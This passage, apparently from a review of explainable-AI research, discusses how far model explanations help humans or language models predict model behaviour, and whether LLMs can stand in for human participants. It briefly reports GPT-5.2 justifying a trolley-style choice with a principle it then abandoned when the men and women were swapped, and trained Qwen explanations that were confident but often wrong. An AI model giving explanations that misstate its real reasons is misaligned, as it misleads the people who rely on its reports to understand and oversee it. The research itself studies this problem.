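This doesn't show that the models' explanations gave their real reasons. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the score fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The other four families also kept about nine tenths of their scores or more. Most of the benefit therefore came from a plausible argument for the answer, and a small part from information about the model that only its own explanation contained.

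All five predictors were wrong for between 5% and 15% of explanations. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

In *Would this change your answer?*, explanations from two Qwen models did not help predictors ranging from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. The paper suggests that its results may differ from Mayne's because the tasks were different. Mayne's cases come from tables with a few named variables, which may be easier to sum up in a sentence or two.

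### Language models in place of people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to make the predictions instead. There is some evidence that this can work. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a user study with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions, though some models matched the human results better than others. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained simpler programs to make the predictions and compared them with people, including the students in Hase and Bansal's study. It reports that the programs did better with explanations that helped people than with those that did not.

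Hong and Roth found that explanations raised a weaker language model's prediction accuracy by about 30 percentage points, a stronger one's by about 15, and people's by two. The language models' first step was to classify each question as answerable or not, so part of their gain may come from answering more questions. On questions that both answered, model and human predictions matched only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random answers. Someone who tested only language models would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people.

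A language model may also ignore the explanation and do the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, some predictors scored above 70% when they knew only the names of the classes. The explained model got half of the test cases wrong, so always giving the true answer would have scored 50%. The predictors must therefore have made many of the same mistakes as the explained model without any information about it. For a model that identified professions, the predictors scored 71.2% whether the explanation linked "dentist" to "teeth" and "dentistry" or to "professor" and "faculty".

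Poché's group had tried to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1". The later paper shows that an explanation can then score well just by revealing which class the label stands for. A dummy explanation that did only this beat all the real ones. The paper recommends including such a dummy in every test, choosing more cases that the explained model gets wrong, and using tasks that the predictor cannot easily solve by itself. It tested only fairly small predictors, with up to 15 billion parameters, so larger ones might make better use of explanations.

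Researchers still use automated predictors to measure which explanations help people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) justifies this by saying that simulation scores correlate with people's ratings of explanations. Hase and Bansal found no such correlation, and a high rating would not show that an explanation helps people predict a model's behavior. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues more generally that language models can complement human participants but not replace them.

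In simulation tests, researchers can probably use an automated predictor to weed out explanations that contain no useful information before they pay people to test the rest. But the predictor can't show that people will notice the information, remember it or cope with the amount of it, which were the problems participants had in Anderson's and Hase's studies.

### Short tasks, lay participants and other uses

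The human experiments were short. Colin's participants took five to eight minutes, Baer's typically took 12, and the Grad-CAM studies in *HIVE* took about seven. People who use a model every day could learn much more from its explanations. But more time is not always enough. Anderson's students had two-hour sessions and still did not get better at predicting the agent.

Few of the participants had relevant expertise. A bird expert might notice things in a heat map of a wing that an online worker would miss, and Kim and colleagues say that an ideal test would involve such experts. But experts also know the right answer more often, and could mistake that knowledge for an understanding of the model. The students in Hase and Bansal's study had some technical training, but most explanations did not measurably help them.

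A more basic objection is that many explanations are not meant for prediction. Someone debugging a model may need to find only one fault. Eight of Anderson's students, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent's value estimates included heavy penalties for harming its allies, even though it seemed to attack them only when it had no other option. This was a real flaw, but a student who spotted it could still mispredict the next attack. But with Colin's husky network, finding the fault was enough to predict many of the outputs, because the network's reliance on the background determined them.

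Baer and colleagues argue that explanations should at least help people predict a model, because those that fail to do so in a controlled test are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This is convincing for someone who has to judge when to rely on a model, but less so for an applicant who wants to contest a refused loan. The applicant may only need to learn that the lender used the wrong income, and doesn't have to predict what the model would do for anyone else. Whether the correct income would change the decision is still a counterfactual question, but the lender can answer it by running the model again.
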